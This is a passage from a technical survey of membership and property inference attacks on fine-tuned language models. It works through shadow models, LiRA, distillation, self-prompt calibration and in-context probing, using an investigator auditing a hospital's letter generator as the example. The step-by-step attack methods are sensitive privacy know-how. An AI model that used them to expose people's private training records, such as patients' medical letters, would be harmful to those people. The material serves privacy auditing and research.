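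Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured how bad the estimate can be on a more recent model. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 educational texts. Compared with the public version, the average loss per token fell by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on unseen texts from the same source. More than four-fifths of the improvement on members therefore came from learning the subject and style, and only the remaining 0.062 came from training on the particular text. An attacker who uses the public version as the comparison measures mainly how much a text resembles the training data in general.

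That resemblance affects the ranking because it varies from text to text. If it were uniform, it would add the same amount to every score and leave their order unchanged. The largest improvements were on specialised terms, which were about as common in non-members as in members, and a few such terms can dominate a text's average. A shadow model trained on the same source would have improved on those terms too, so subtracting its loss removes most of the effect. Chen and colleagues instead count the short runs of words on which the target does better than the shadow model, so no single term matters much. They report that their attack still outperforms others when the shadow model is a poor match.

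Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested the other half of the explanation, the claim that attack classifiers transfer easily. They trained ten public transformers, the design behind most current language models, on three text collections each, which gave them 30 combinations of model and dataset with known members. They describe the method as working without shadow models, but these 30 models serve as shadow models, except that they don't imitate any particular target. The attack classifier learned from the word-by-word differences between each trained model's predictions and those of its base model.

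An attack classifier trained on 18,000 texts from a single combination of model and dataset had an AUC of 0.998 on new texts from that combination and 0.796 on unfamiliar models and datasets. Spreading the same number of texts across all 30 combinations raised the AUC on unfamiliar ones to 0.860, and the attack did almost equally well on familiar ones. Attack classifiers do not transfer automatically because they also learn quirks of their shadow data, so an attacker who can't get the right data should prefer several different sources to a large amount from one.

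The final version, trained on 540,000 texts, also worked on computer code, although its shadow data contained only prose. Averaged over seven unfamiliar transformers, the AUC was 0.927 on prose and 0.851 on code. Most of that drop is probably because code is harder to attack, since a rival method that trains no attack classifier fell almost as far, from 0.904 to 0.834.

This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. The classifier that Ilić and colleagues trained had calibration built in, since its most important features compared the target with its base model. None of these studies ran an attack classifier and a calibrated attack on the same target with the same mismatched shadow data. Signal strength may also account for some of the contrast, because a strong signal can survive a mismatch that would hide a weak one. Song and Shmatikov judged a person's writing as a whole,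 while Mattern and colleagues judged one short text at a time.

Overlap between the shadow data and the target's training data also affects the two methods differently. Shokri and colleagues kept the two datasets apart and called this the worst case for the attacker, because shared records would make the shadow models more like the target. Wu and Cao say that the datasets should be largely separate, but that this is hard to ensure. Both can be right, because overlap helps an attack classifier learn the general rule but can mislead an investigator who uses a shadow generator for calibration. If that generator trained on the patient's letter without the investigator knowing, its loss on the letter will be low too, and the comparison will hide the evidence.

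Something like this may have happened to Ilić and colleagues. Their attack averaged an AUC of 0.908 on unfamiliar transformers, but only 0.781 when the target was Llama-2-7B and the texts came from Wikipedia. They suspect that the base model had already trained on those articles, so training on them again changed little.

### Synthetic records

An attacker without real records can make up fake ones. Shokri and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the purchase data with 100 shopping styles, against a model built with Google's service. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, given that half of the tested records were members.

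| Shadow data | Shadow models | Precision | Recall | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real purchase records | 20 | 0.935 | 0.994 | 7% |
| Records drawn from product statistics | 20 | 0.795 | 0.991 | 26% |
| Records found by querying the target | 8 | 0.896 | 0.526 | 6% |

For the statistical version, the attacker needs to know only how often people buy each product. The researchers generated 187,300 shoppers by choosing each of the 600 products independently, according to its overall purchase frequency. This ignores every connection between products, such as people who buy nappies also buying baby food. The attack still found nearly all the members, but produced almost four times as many false alarms. One possible reason is that shadow models can fit such patternless shoppers only by memorising them and give low confidence on all the others, so the attack classifier treats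 the target's ordinary confidence about a real shopper as a sign of membership. Truex and colleagues suggest including known connections, such as how often two diseases occur together.

The other method needs no knowledge of the population, only access to the target. It relies on the idea that a record which the target confidently assigns to a class probably resembles the training records in that class. To make a shopper of style 37, the attacker runs a hill-climbing search, which keeps any change that improves the result and discards the rest:

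1. Start with a random record, which for purchases means 600 coin flips, and query the target for its probability of style 37.
2. Change 128 randomly chosen entries and query again. If the probability is at least as high as before, keep the new record. Otherwise go back to the last one kept.
3. Repeat. After 10 rejections in a row, halve the number of entries to change, but never go below 4. Large changes explore widely at the start, and small ones refine a promising record later.
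4. Once the target ranks style 37 above every other style, with a probability over 0.2, accept the record into the shadow data with a chance equal to that probability. If it isn't accepted, continue searching.

The search took an average of 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million for the 30,000 records the researchers generated. The shadow models' non-members came from the same search, so the attack classifier had to learn how confidence differs between synthetic records that a shadow model trained on and those it didn't, not just recognise confident predictions.

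For most styles, precision was close to that with real data, but for a few it was below 0.1, and overall the attack missed nearly half of the members. The styles with the worst precision each made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data, and some had fewer than 30 of its 10,000 records. With so few examples, the target was not confident about any region of the space of possible shoppers, so the search had no rising confidence to follow. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible records, too many to search at random. The attack therefore did worst on small groups, whose members may have the most to lose from exposure.

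Shokri and colleagues also doubted that the method would work for high-resolution images. Salem and colleagues object that it suits only yes-or-no features, that services charge for each query, and that millions of queries might alert the provider. Truex and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker finds one record that the model classifies with high confidence, samples many others close to it, and gives them all the same class without further queries.

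Neither approach works directly for discharge letters. Words drawn independently from frequency tables don't form sentences, and changing words at random would take far too long to produce a plausible letter. But when the target is a text generator, an attacker can get shadow data much faster by having it write imitation letters.

### Checking how close the data are

An attacker can't compare the shadow data with the hospital's letters directly, but can check most of what matters before relying on a result.

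1. **Collect known non-members.** *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025), which concerns models that process images along with text, suggests using data posted after the target's release. For the hospital, these would be letters written so soon after it built the generator that the difference in date matters little.
2. **Try to tell them from the shadow data.** Train a simple classifier on the words alone, as Das and colleagues did with the Wikipedia test set. If it separates the collected letters from the shadow data easily, the two differ in subject or format. This step needs no queries to the target.
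3. **Compare average losses.** Train a shadow model and measure its loss and the target's on the collected letters. Mattern and colleagues found that calibration paid off only when the averages nearly matched. If the target returns only text, use a measure such as coverage instead.
4. **Compare losses letter by letter.** Two models can agree on average and still disagree about each letter. Measure how widely the differences in loss vary, and compare that with how much training on a letter lowers a shadow model's loss on it. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the training effect was about three times the variation between two almost identical models. If the variation is several times the training effect, calibration will not work on single letters.
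5. **Test an attack classifier away from home.** Try it on a shadow model trained on text from a different source. For the single-combination classifier that Ilić and colleagues trained, this test showed the fall from 0.998 to 0.796.
6. **Count false alarms on the known non-members.** Every flag among them is an error. If the attack flags far more of them than it flagged among the shadow models' own non-members, the cut-off does not suit the target. In the Reddit audit with 50 ranked words, this check would have shown 97% of non-members flagged.

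## Matching the target model's architecture and training

Even with letters from the right source, the investigator's shadow generators can behave differently from the hospital's because the investigator built them differently. The investigator may not know the target's architecture (the design of the network), its size, its training recipe or how many passes it made over the letters. The recipe includes settings such as the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text). An outsider will almost never know the order of the letters in training either, but the OLMo 2 experiment suggests that this makes little difference.

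### How a wrong guess changes the scores

The LiRA example used text A, a letter about a rare disorder. Its average loss was 2.0 (spread 0.2) in shadow models trained with it and 2.6 (spread 0.3) in models trained without it. The table shows how the ratio changes when the target differs from the shadow models. These losses are invented too.

| How the target differs | Text A is | Target's loss | Ratio |
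|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | a member | 2.0 | 11 |
| No difference | a non-member | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| Larger, so every loss is 0.5 lower | a non-member | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Fewer passes, so training on the letter lowers its loss by only 0.2 | a member | 2.4 | 0.25 |

A larger model usually predicts all text better, including text it never trained on, so an ordinary non-member looks like a member if the shadow models are too small. If the shadow models made too many passes over their training data, they exaggerate how much training lowers a text's loss, and a real member can look like a non-member. The number of passes can also greatly affect how well the attack works. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the AUC on the same model rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

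An attacker can subtract a gap between the shadow and target models that is the same for every text. A difference in architecture may be harder to correct, because different texts can be difficult for each model to predict, and the error then varies from text to text.

### Tests with the wrong settings

The audit by Song and Shmatikov still worked when the shadow models differed from the target models in several ways at once. The target models were one-layer LSTM recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, trained for 30 epochs with the Adam optimiser. For this test, the ten shadow models used a different recurrent unit (GRU), each had a different size from 64 to 352 units, and all were trained for 50 epochs with another optimiser and a higher learning rate. When the settings matched, the audit had made no mistakes.

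| Task | Accuracy | AUC | Members missed (of 300) | Non-members wrongly flagged (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1 | 5 |
| Translation | 0.965 | 0.981 | 1 | 20 |
| Film dialogue | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0 | 13 |

The last two columns follow from the published precision and recall. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, so the cut-off learned from the mismatched models was slightly too lenient. Using ten sizes may have helped by keeping the attack classifier from relying on the quirks of any one size. The audit also pooled everything a person had written, so the result is little evidence of how accurate a decision on one letter would be.

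Carlini and colleagues tested how well LiRA works on image classifiers when the attacker guesses wrong about the target's architecture or training, varying one factor at a time. They used 64 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For architecture, they tried three sizes of network from each of two families. LiRA worked best when the shadow models had the target's exact architecture, but a similar network from the same family did almost as well. The choice of optimiser hardly mattered.

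A wrong guess about data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or shifted ones) hurt the attack most. The attacker uses this guess both to train the shadow models and to query the target with altered copies of the image under test. When the guess was right, the extra queries raised the share of members found from 5.6% to 8.4%.

Text generators usually train on unaugmented text, so this finding has no direct equivalent for discharge letters. Augmentation matters for images partly because it limits how closely a model fits each exact picture. For text, the number of passes over the training data probably has the most similar effect.

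Carlini and colleagues also attacked published image classifiers that others had trained. Against a 34-layer network, shadow models with 18 or 50 layers found 4% of members, while shadow models with 34 layers found 5%. The attacker in this test had the target's training images and training code, and lacked only the architecture.

Adjusting the shadow models until they overfit as much as the target does isn't enough to find the right settings. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Carlini and colleagues trained, some pairs had the same gap between training and test accuracy, yet one model was 100 times more vulnerable than the other.

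Auditors often avoid the problem by giving the attacker the target model's architecture. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), which tests methods for removing a record's influence from a trained model, defends this choice on the grounds that many organisations use standard designs an attacker could guess, and that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Using the same architecture also rules out architectural differences as an explanation for the result.

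### A mismatch diagnosed and partly corrected

Hisamoto and colleagues' attack on translation models failed on single sentences, but not because of a mismatch between the shadow and target models. They then tried the easier task of determining whether a group of 500 sentences had been in the training data. The groups did carry a signal, but the mismatch kept the attack from detecting it.

For each group, they counted how many translations fell into each narrow band of BLEU scores, and also computed a BLEU score for the whole group. They trained five types of attack classifier on 6,000 groups translated by some of the shadow translators and tested them on groups translated by others.

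| Attack classifier | Accuracy on held-out shadow translators | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy on the target after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 68.1% | 50% | 59% |
| Decision tree | 64.4% | 52% | 61% |
| Naive Bayes | 70.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.5% | 51% | 50% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 70.0% | 50% | 52% |

The classifiers labelled almost every group as a member when applied to the target, because the target was a better translator than the shadow models. It had six layers where the shadow translators had four, and had trained on almost twice as many sentence pairs. It scored 42.6 BLEU on a standard set of news articles, while the shadow translators averaged 38.6.

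Suppose the shadow translators scored 40 on groups they had trained on and 38 on other groups, and a classifier learned a cut-off of 39. A target that is 4 points better on everything would score 44 and 42, and the classifier would label both groups as members. Subtracting 4 brings the scores back to 40 and 38, on either side of the cut-off. Hisamoto and colleagues made this kind of correction by subtracting the average difference in BLEU from the values they gave to the classifiers. A real attacker could estimate the difference by comparing the target's score with the shadow translators' score on sentences with known translations.

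The correction raised the accuracy of two classifiers to about 60% and barely changed that of the other three. Even that gain is uncertain, because the 50,000 test sentences make only 100 groups, and guessing on 100 groups gives an accuracy between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. An attacker would also have had trouble choosing the right classifier, because the two that did best on the shadow translators gained little or nothing from the correction.

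The target's larger training set may have caused a problem besides the difference in quality. A model that trains on more sentences usually retains less about each one, so the target's scores for members and non-members were probably closer together than the shadow translators' scores. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gap between the two groups.

Hisamoto and colleagues also tried ranking the groups by the perceptron's score and labelling a chosen share at the top as members. A uniform gain in quality doesn't change the ranking, so this method avoids the cut-off. Accuracy was much higher than the original 50% for some shares, but the attacker needs a good idea of how many groups are members.

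The hospital's investigator could diagnose the same fault by comparing the shadow generators' average losses on known non-members with the target's. A remedy that takes little extra compute is to save copies of each shadow generator at several points in training and use those whose average loss is closest to the target's. If the hospital's generator is larger than the shadow generators, though, even the closest copies may not be close enough.

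### Mismatch in current language models

Hayes and colleagues trained every shadow model with the target's exact recipe, so their results don't show how much worse the attack performs when the attacker guesses the recipe wrong. The AUC in their experiments did seem to depend on the learning rate, so an attacker who guesses that rate wrong may misjudge how much training on a text lowers the model's loss on it.

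Ilić and colleagues tested a mismatch in architecture. They trained their attack classifier only on transformers, which compare each word in a text with the words before it, and then ran it without further training on three models of other kinds. Mamba and RWKV-4 instead carry forward a running summary of the text, while RecurrentGemma combines a running summary with comparisons over short stretches.

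| | Seven unfamiliar transformers | Mamba | RWKV-4 | RecurrentGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, loss alone | 0.622 | 0.867 | 0.786 | 0.860 |
| AUC, fixed rule | 0.887 | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.915 |
| AUC, attack classifier | 0.908 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.936 |
| Members found at 0.1% false positives, fixed rule | 6.1% | 24.0% | 27.7% | 22.6% |
| Members found at 0.1% false positives, attack classifier | 17.1% | 24.0% | 29.2% | 16.6% |

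The fixed rule, an earlier attack by the same group, needs no attack classifier. It measures how the probabilities of the words that the target predicts wrongly differ between the target and its base model.

The attack classifier's AUC was higher on the three unfamiliar designs than on transformers, but those models were easier targets, since the loss alone also did much better on them. At the strict threshold, the classifier found almost three times as many members as the fixed rule on transformers, but the two were about equal on average on the other designs. The advantage it had learned from transformers did not carry over to the most confident identifications, so a mismatch can do harm that the AUC doesn't show.

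The attack also still depends on a close match between the target and its own base model, which it uses for comparison and which has the same architecture. It needs both models' full output at every position. The mismatch affected only the attack classifier. Calibrating with a shadow model of a different design would be harder, and neither study tested it.

### Training shadow models on the target's answers

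An attacker can train shadow models to reproduce the target's answers instead of guessing how the target was built. Developers normally use this technique, called distillation, to make a small model imitate a large one. *GLiRA* (Galichin, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) combines distillation with the offline version of LiRA.

1. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data, leaving out the records under test.
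2. They send each record to the target and keep the probabilities it returns.
3. They train each shadow model on a random selection of these records, but teach it to match the target's probabilities. In the best setting the shadow models ignored the correct answers altogether.
4. They measure how the shadow models score the record under test, and check whether the target's score is unusually confident by comparison.

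Distilled shadow models train on independent records, as other shadow models do, but the target supplies the answers, as it does for a substitute model. Distillation works only because the shadow models never train on the target's answer to the record under test, so they can't copy its confidence on that record. They learn how the target responds to records in general, which gives a good estimate of how it would respond to this one if it hadn't trained on it.

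The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The target was a 34-layer ResNet, and the shadow models used either the same architecture or an older one, VGG16. CINIC-10 is a larger image dataset with the same ten categories as CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Shadow models' design | Ordinary shadow models | Distilled shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 2.30% | 6.14% |
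| CIFAR-10 | Different | 3.18% | 4.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same | 9.13% | 17.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | Different | 6.62% | 14.65% |
| CINIC-10 | Same | 3.18% | 5.02% |
| CINIC-10 | Different | 3.89% | 4.93% |

Distilled models found more members than ordinary shadow models in every row, and they also did better when their architecture matched the target's. Ordinary shadow models did slightly better with the wrong architecture on two of the three datasets. Giving the attacker the right architecture is therefore not always the worst case for privacy, though the differences are small enough that chance may explain them.

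Distillation also helped when the attacker misjudged how much data the target was trained on. When the shadow models trained on 75,000 images and the target on 50,000, the ordinary attack became noticeably weaker, probably because the shadow models generalised better than the target. The distilled attack's performance hardly changed, though it weakened when the shadow images came from a different source.

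*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later found a much smaller benefit on a 50-layer network. At the same false-positive rate, GLiRA identified 0.90% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.94% for ordinary LiRA. On CIFAR-100, GLiRA identified 3.88% and LiRA 2.71%.

Du and colleagues argue that plain distillation teaches shadow models only how the target treats non-members. Their method trains each shadow model in two stages. The model first learns to match the target's probabilities, with extra weight on the correct class and the most likely wrong one. A copy saved at this point represents the target without the record under test. The model then trains normally for 20 more epochs on records that the target finds easy, 100 per class, to show how its scores change on records it has trained on. The attack checks whether the target's score on the record under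 test is closer to the scores from before this second stage or after it.

An attack with ten such models found 3.42% of members on CIFAR-10. This fell to 2.46% when plain distillation replaced the first stage, and to 1.46% when ordinary shadow training replaced it. The attack took less than 7 hours on one GPU, compared with about 142 hours for LiRA with 256 shadow models. It needs fewer models because the target's answers remove some of the variation between them. Ordinary shadow models differ in ways unrelated to the target, and the attacker has to average those differences away.

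The saving in computation requires more queries to the target. In ordinary shadow training, the attacker does not need to query the target until testing a record. In the GLiRA experiments, each shadow model trained on 20,000 to 50,000 records with the target's answers. An attacker who stores these answers can reuse them for all 128 models, so the total number of queries need not be much higher than that. Querying the target again at every training step, as the published algorithm literally specifies, would take 256 million queries on CIFAR-10. A provider might notice even the tens of thousands of queries needed when the answers are reused.

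Both groups tested only classifiers, mostly of images, so their results don't show that the method works on text generators. The closest equivalent for text is the borderline case that Wu and Cao describe, in which a comparison model learns from text that the target wrote. This imitates the target more loosely, and there is a risk that the target reproduces parts of the patient's letter. The comparison model would then train on them too, and its loss on the letter would fall along with the target's.

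For the hospital's generator, direct distillation would also require far more data from the target. A classifier with 100 classes returns 100 numbers per record. For 5,000 letters of 400 words, the generator would have to return probabilities for 30,000 possible words at each of 2 million positions. If the service returned only text, the investigator would get one word per position and need 2 million queries. When Du and colleagues gave their shadow models only the target's chosen class instead of its probabilities, the share of members found fell from 3.42% to 2.03%, which was still more than ordinary shadow training achieved. But one word out of 30,000 probably gives much less information about a generator's probabilities than one class out of ten gives about a classifier's.

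## Attacking a fine-tuned language model whose base model is public

Matching the target is much easier if the hospital started from a public base model. The investigator can download the same model, so they know its architecture, its size and its weights before it was trained on discharge letters. They only have to guess how the hospital fine-tuned it, and repeating that stage takes little compute. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned and tested each combination of model and dataset within an hour on a single GPU, including models with 7 billion parameters. Training one such model from scratch would take trillions of tokens.

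Fine-tuned models also leak more, because private datasets are small and developers usually train on them for several passes. Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on news text and attacked it after each pass. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they identified 54% of members after one pass and 90% after three.

### The steps

1. Identify the base model. If the hospital hasn't named it, the investigator has to guess.
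2. Gather shadow data, such as letters from other hospitals, leaving out the patient's letter.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the shadow data, in roughly the way the hospital is likely to have done it.
4. Measure the loss on the patient's letter in the hospital's generator and in the shadow generator, and subtract the first from the second.
5. Compare the difference with those for letters that the hospital cannot have used, and flag the patient's letter if its difference is unusually large.

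A popular shortcut is to skip the second and third steps and compare the target with the base model instead of a shadow model. Chen and colleagues call this the most principled comparison because any difference between the two models must come from fine-tuning. But their own figures show that most of that difference comes from learning the subject and style of the fine-tuning data, not from any one text.

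All of these comparisons require the target's loss on a text the attacker submits. An attacker can get this loss if the fine-tuned model is public, and vLLM, a common program for running language models, can return it for any prompt.

### Using the target's own text as shadow data

The second step is the hard one, because the hospital's letters are private and other letters may not resemble them closely enough. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* by using text generated by the target as the shadow data. Their attacker can see the target's generated text and probabilities, and can fine-tune the same base model.

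The attacker takes short openings from public text of the same general kind and has the target continue them. The main experiments used 10,000 continuations of 128 tokens each to fine-tune one copy of the base model, the shadow model, for four passes. The score is how much more probable a text is than slightly altered versions of itself in the target, minus the same quantity in the shadow model. The altered versions serve the same purpose as in the attack by Mattern and colleagues.

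The targets were four base models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on 10,000 texts from Wikipedia, from a news collection and from a set of news articles used for summarisation. The table averages the results over the 12 combinations.

| Attack | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.58 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
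| Comparison with the base model | 0.70 | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Comparison with a shadow model trained on public text of the same kind | 0.75 | 13.9% | 3.1% |
| Self-prompt calibration | 0.92 | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The last column is rough, because each test had only 1,000 non-members and a rate of 0.1% therefore allows a single false alarm.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the shadow model. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the average AUC on two of the base models fell from 0.92 to 0.65. Removing only the altered versions lowered the average to 0.89, so an attacker who wants to save queries could leave them out.

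The method works without a similar dataset because the target has already learned what the private texts are like. Given the words "Admitted with", the hospital's generator would produce a letter with the hospital's headings, abbreviations and mix of illnesses. A shadow generator trained on thousands of such letters learns the same features, so they cancel out in the comparison. In tests on LLaMA-7B, generated shadow data did almost as well as real text from the same source as the training data. Unrelated openings lowered the attack's performance by at most 3.6%, and 1,000 queries gave results comparable to 10,000.

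### When self-prompting may fail

Wu and Cao note that the generated text may carry over too much of the training data. Any comparison model that learns from the target's writing has the same risk. Even a partial carry-over weakens the evidence. In Chen and colleagues' figures, training on a particular text accounted for only 0.062 of the fall in its loss. If the shadow generator got a third of that reduction from phrases the target repeated, about 0.041 would remain.

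Wu and Cao also expect problems when the training data mix several formats. If a hospital trained on letters, laboratory tables and appointment notes, but the investigator's openings all look like letters, the generated data may contain few tables. The shadow generator would then give a poor estimate of how hard a table is to predict.

The attack may also need too many queries. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that an attacker with a tight query limit could not generate enough text. The finding that 1,000 queries are enough weakens this objection, although scoring each text with altered versions takes about 42 passes through the models.

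A larger doubt is how far the reported detection rates carry over to other targets. Ilić and colleagues ran the published code unchanged against GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and it found 17.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with the 67.3% originally reported. The original target had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for up to 10 passes, while the later one had 124 million and trained for three. Much of the gap may therefore reflect how heavily each target had trained on its data.

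### Attacks that train nothing

Two recent attacks do without a shadow model. The one by Ilić and colleagues is the fixed rule that appeared in the tests on unfamiliar architectures. It needs the target's probabilities and the public base model, and it runs each text through each model once:

1. Find the positions where the target's top guess for the next word is wrong.
2. At each of these positions, measure how far the log probability of the true word differs between the target and the base model.
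3. Add up all the rises, add up all the falls, and divide the first total by the second.

Suppose the generator guesses wrongly at five places in a letter, and the log probabilities of the true words there have changed by +0.9, +0.4, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.3. The rises total 1.6 and the falls 0.5, so the score, their ratio, is 3.2. A high score suggests that the letter is a member.

Wrong guesses are informative because training pushes the true word up more when its current probability is low. The push is proportional to one minus that probability, so a word at 0.9 gets a push of 0.1 and a word at 0.05 gets 0.95. Non-members receive no direct push. On GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, fine-tuning moved the true word up the model's ranking at 69% of the wrongly guessed positions in members and 52% in non-members. Where the guess was right, the figures were 32% in members and 28% in non-members.

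The next table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over three text collections. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones.

| Attack | GPT-2, all parameters fine-tuned | GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 4% | 2% |
| Comparison with the base model's loss | 7% | 4% |
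| Self-prompt calibration | 22% | 10% |
| Fixed rule | 63% | 24% |

With GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, the fixed rule found 14.0% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while self-prompt calibration found 1.8%. The tests used 10,000 non-members, so this rate allows ten false positives. Self-prompt calibration had the higher AUC in one of the nine combinations (0.780 against 0.771, for Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text), but it still found fewer members there at a 1% false-positive rate.

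The fine-tuning method made more difference than model size. On the news articles, the fixed rule found 99% of members when Ilić and colleagues updated all of Llama-2-7B's parameters, and 18% when they used LoRA. For GPT-2 the figures were 83% and 1.5%. But LoRA does not reliably prevent the attack, since Fu and colleagues also used it for their larger targets and still found many members after more passes. The rule is also more likely to wrongly flag short texts. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the non-members it flagged averaged 94 tokens, against 363 for all non-members, so a brief letter would need a stricter threshold.

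Chen and colleagues found that members and non-members differ most clearly at the words that the fine-tuned model predicts worse than its base model does. Learning a new subject lowers the probability of other words, but by less in texts that the model trained on. Their attack, which uses only the base model for comparison, found 14.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over 11 datasets, while the strongest rival found 5.2%.

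Lu and colleagues' attack requires only the target's probabilities, not a shadow model or the base model. It relies on diminishing returns in training. When they continued training a fine-tuned model on a mixture of members and non-members, the loss fell by an average of 0.125 on members and 0.368 on non-members, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the members. An outsider can't train the hospital's generator further, but a language model also adapts to examples in its prompt. The attacker therefore puts a related example before the text being tested and measures how much more probable the text becomes, with a small rise suggesting that the text is a member.

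The example can come from a public dataset or from the text itself. An investigator could blank out about half of the words in the patient's letter, put this version before the full letter, and repeat with different blanks. An example with few blanks reveals too much of the letter to any model, and one with nearly all the words missing helps no model. The example only loosely imitates a training step, as its effect had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the effect of one real step.

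The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%. All the targets had three billion parameters or slightly fewer, and Lu and colleagues fully fine-tuned them for two passes.

| Attack | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: patient questions | Medical instructions | News | Pythia-2.8B: patient questions | Medical instructions | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 4.2% | 26.6% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 2.0% |
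| Comparison with the base model | 1.8% | 7.8% | 35.4% | 1.6% | 24.4% | 19.1% |
| Shadow model trained on real text from the same source | 1.2% | 16.6% | 38.8% | 1.0% | 41.4% | 39.0% |
| The same, scored with altered versions as by Fu and colleagues | 3.4% | 48.6% | 60.2% | 2.0% | 37.4% | 53.1% |
| In-context probing with the text itself | 17.2% | 32.6% | 51.8% | 12.2% | 27.0% | 14.4% |

In-context probing did best only on the patients' questions, where every other attack failed, but these are the texts most like a hospital's. On the other two datasets, the best attack always used a shadow model. The fourth row does not fairly test self-prompting, because its shadow model was trained on real text held out from the target's own dataset, which an outsider would not have. Probing did worse on Pythia, probably because that model was not trained to follow instructions and makes less use of examples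 in its prompt.

In-context probing can also work when the service returns only text. Lu and colleagues replaced the real probabilities with estimates from He and colleagues' method and got AUCs of 0.914, 0.781 and 0.935 on the three datasets with the Llama model. They did not report how many members this version of the attack found at a low false-positive rate.

### Inferring a proportion instead of a member

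Because the attacker knows everything about the shadow data, they can use labels other than membership. In property inference, they fine-tune each shadow model on a dataset with a different share of records that have some attribute, label the model with that share, and learn to predict the share from the model's behaviour. Applied to the hospital's generator, this might reveal what fraction of the letters concern patients with HIV, without showing whether any particular person is among them.

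Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, built a benchmark called PropInfer from ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. Their targets trained on 6,500 conversations, of which 30%, 50% or 70% came from female patients. They compared two attacks with different access:

- With plain prompting, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. They send an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collect 2,000 continuations for each of three openings, have GPT-4o label the patient's gender in each, and count.
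- With shadow models, the attacker also knows the base model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset, and has similar conversations that differ only in the share of women. They fine-tune five or six shadow models at each of seven shares from 20% to 80%, generate about 100,000 texts per opening from each, and record how often certain words appear. An attack model then learns to predict the share from these frequencies.

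In membership inference, one shadow model supplies thousands of labelled records. Here it supplies only one labelled example, so all the shadow models together supply about 40. With so few examples, an attack model that used the whole vocabulary would fit chance patterns. Huang and colleagues got the best results with 30 to 35 words. Useful words included "her", "himself" and "ovaries".

They also fine-tuned the targets either on only the doctor's answers, as for a chatbot that replies to patients, or on the whole conversation. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

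| Base model | Plain prompting, answers only | Shadow models, answers only | Plain prompting, whole conversations | Shadow models, whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-8B | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

An attacker who always answered 50% would have an average error of 13.3 points. When the target had trained on whole conversations, both attacks had far lower errors. Plain prompting was more accurate than the shadow models on all three base models, and it required much less work and less knowledge. With Llama-3, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below 2 points.

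Shadow models helped when the target had trained only on answers. Patients mostly reveal their gender in their questions, which these targets had not learned to write, so the generated questions still reflected the base model. Before fine-tuning, the three base models produced 63% to 68% female patients, and plain prompting did worst when the true share was 30%. The shadow models had the same bias, so the attack model could learn to correct for it. The correction was modest, and with Pythia the attack did hardly better than always answering 50%. The test slightly favoured the shadow models, because the three true shares were among the seven they had trained on.

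The correction also depends on using the right base model. When Huang and colleagues attacked Llama-1 targets trained on answers with shadow models built from Llama-3, the error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20. Always answering 50% gives a 20-point error at both shares, so the attack probably provided no useful information. For targets trained on whole conversations, the wrong base model made little difference.

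Plain prompting also gave estimates of how common certain medical conditions were. With Llama-3 trained on whole conversations, the estimate was off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (true share 5.1%) and 1.8 for digestive disorders (12.7%). For childbirth it was off by 4.6 points (10.6%), perhaps because the base model almost never generated conversations about childbirth.

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) repeats both attacks on ChatDoctor and on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation tasks where the shares to be inferred range from 2% to 8%. Its shadow-model attack on ChatDoctor uses 35 models, each of which generates 50,000 texts per opening, for a total of more than 5 million texts.

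### Inferring membership from released synthetic text

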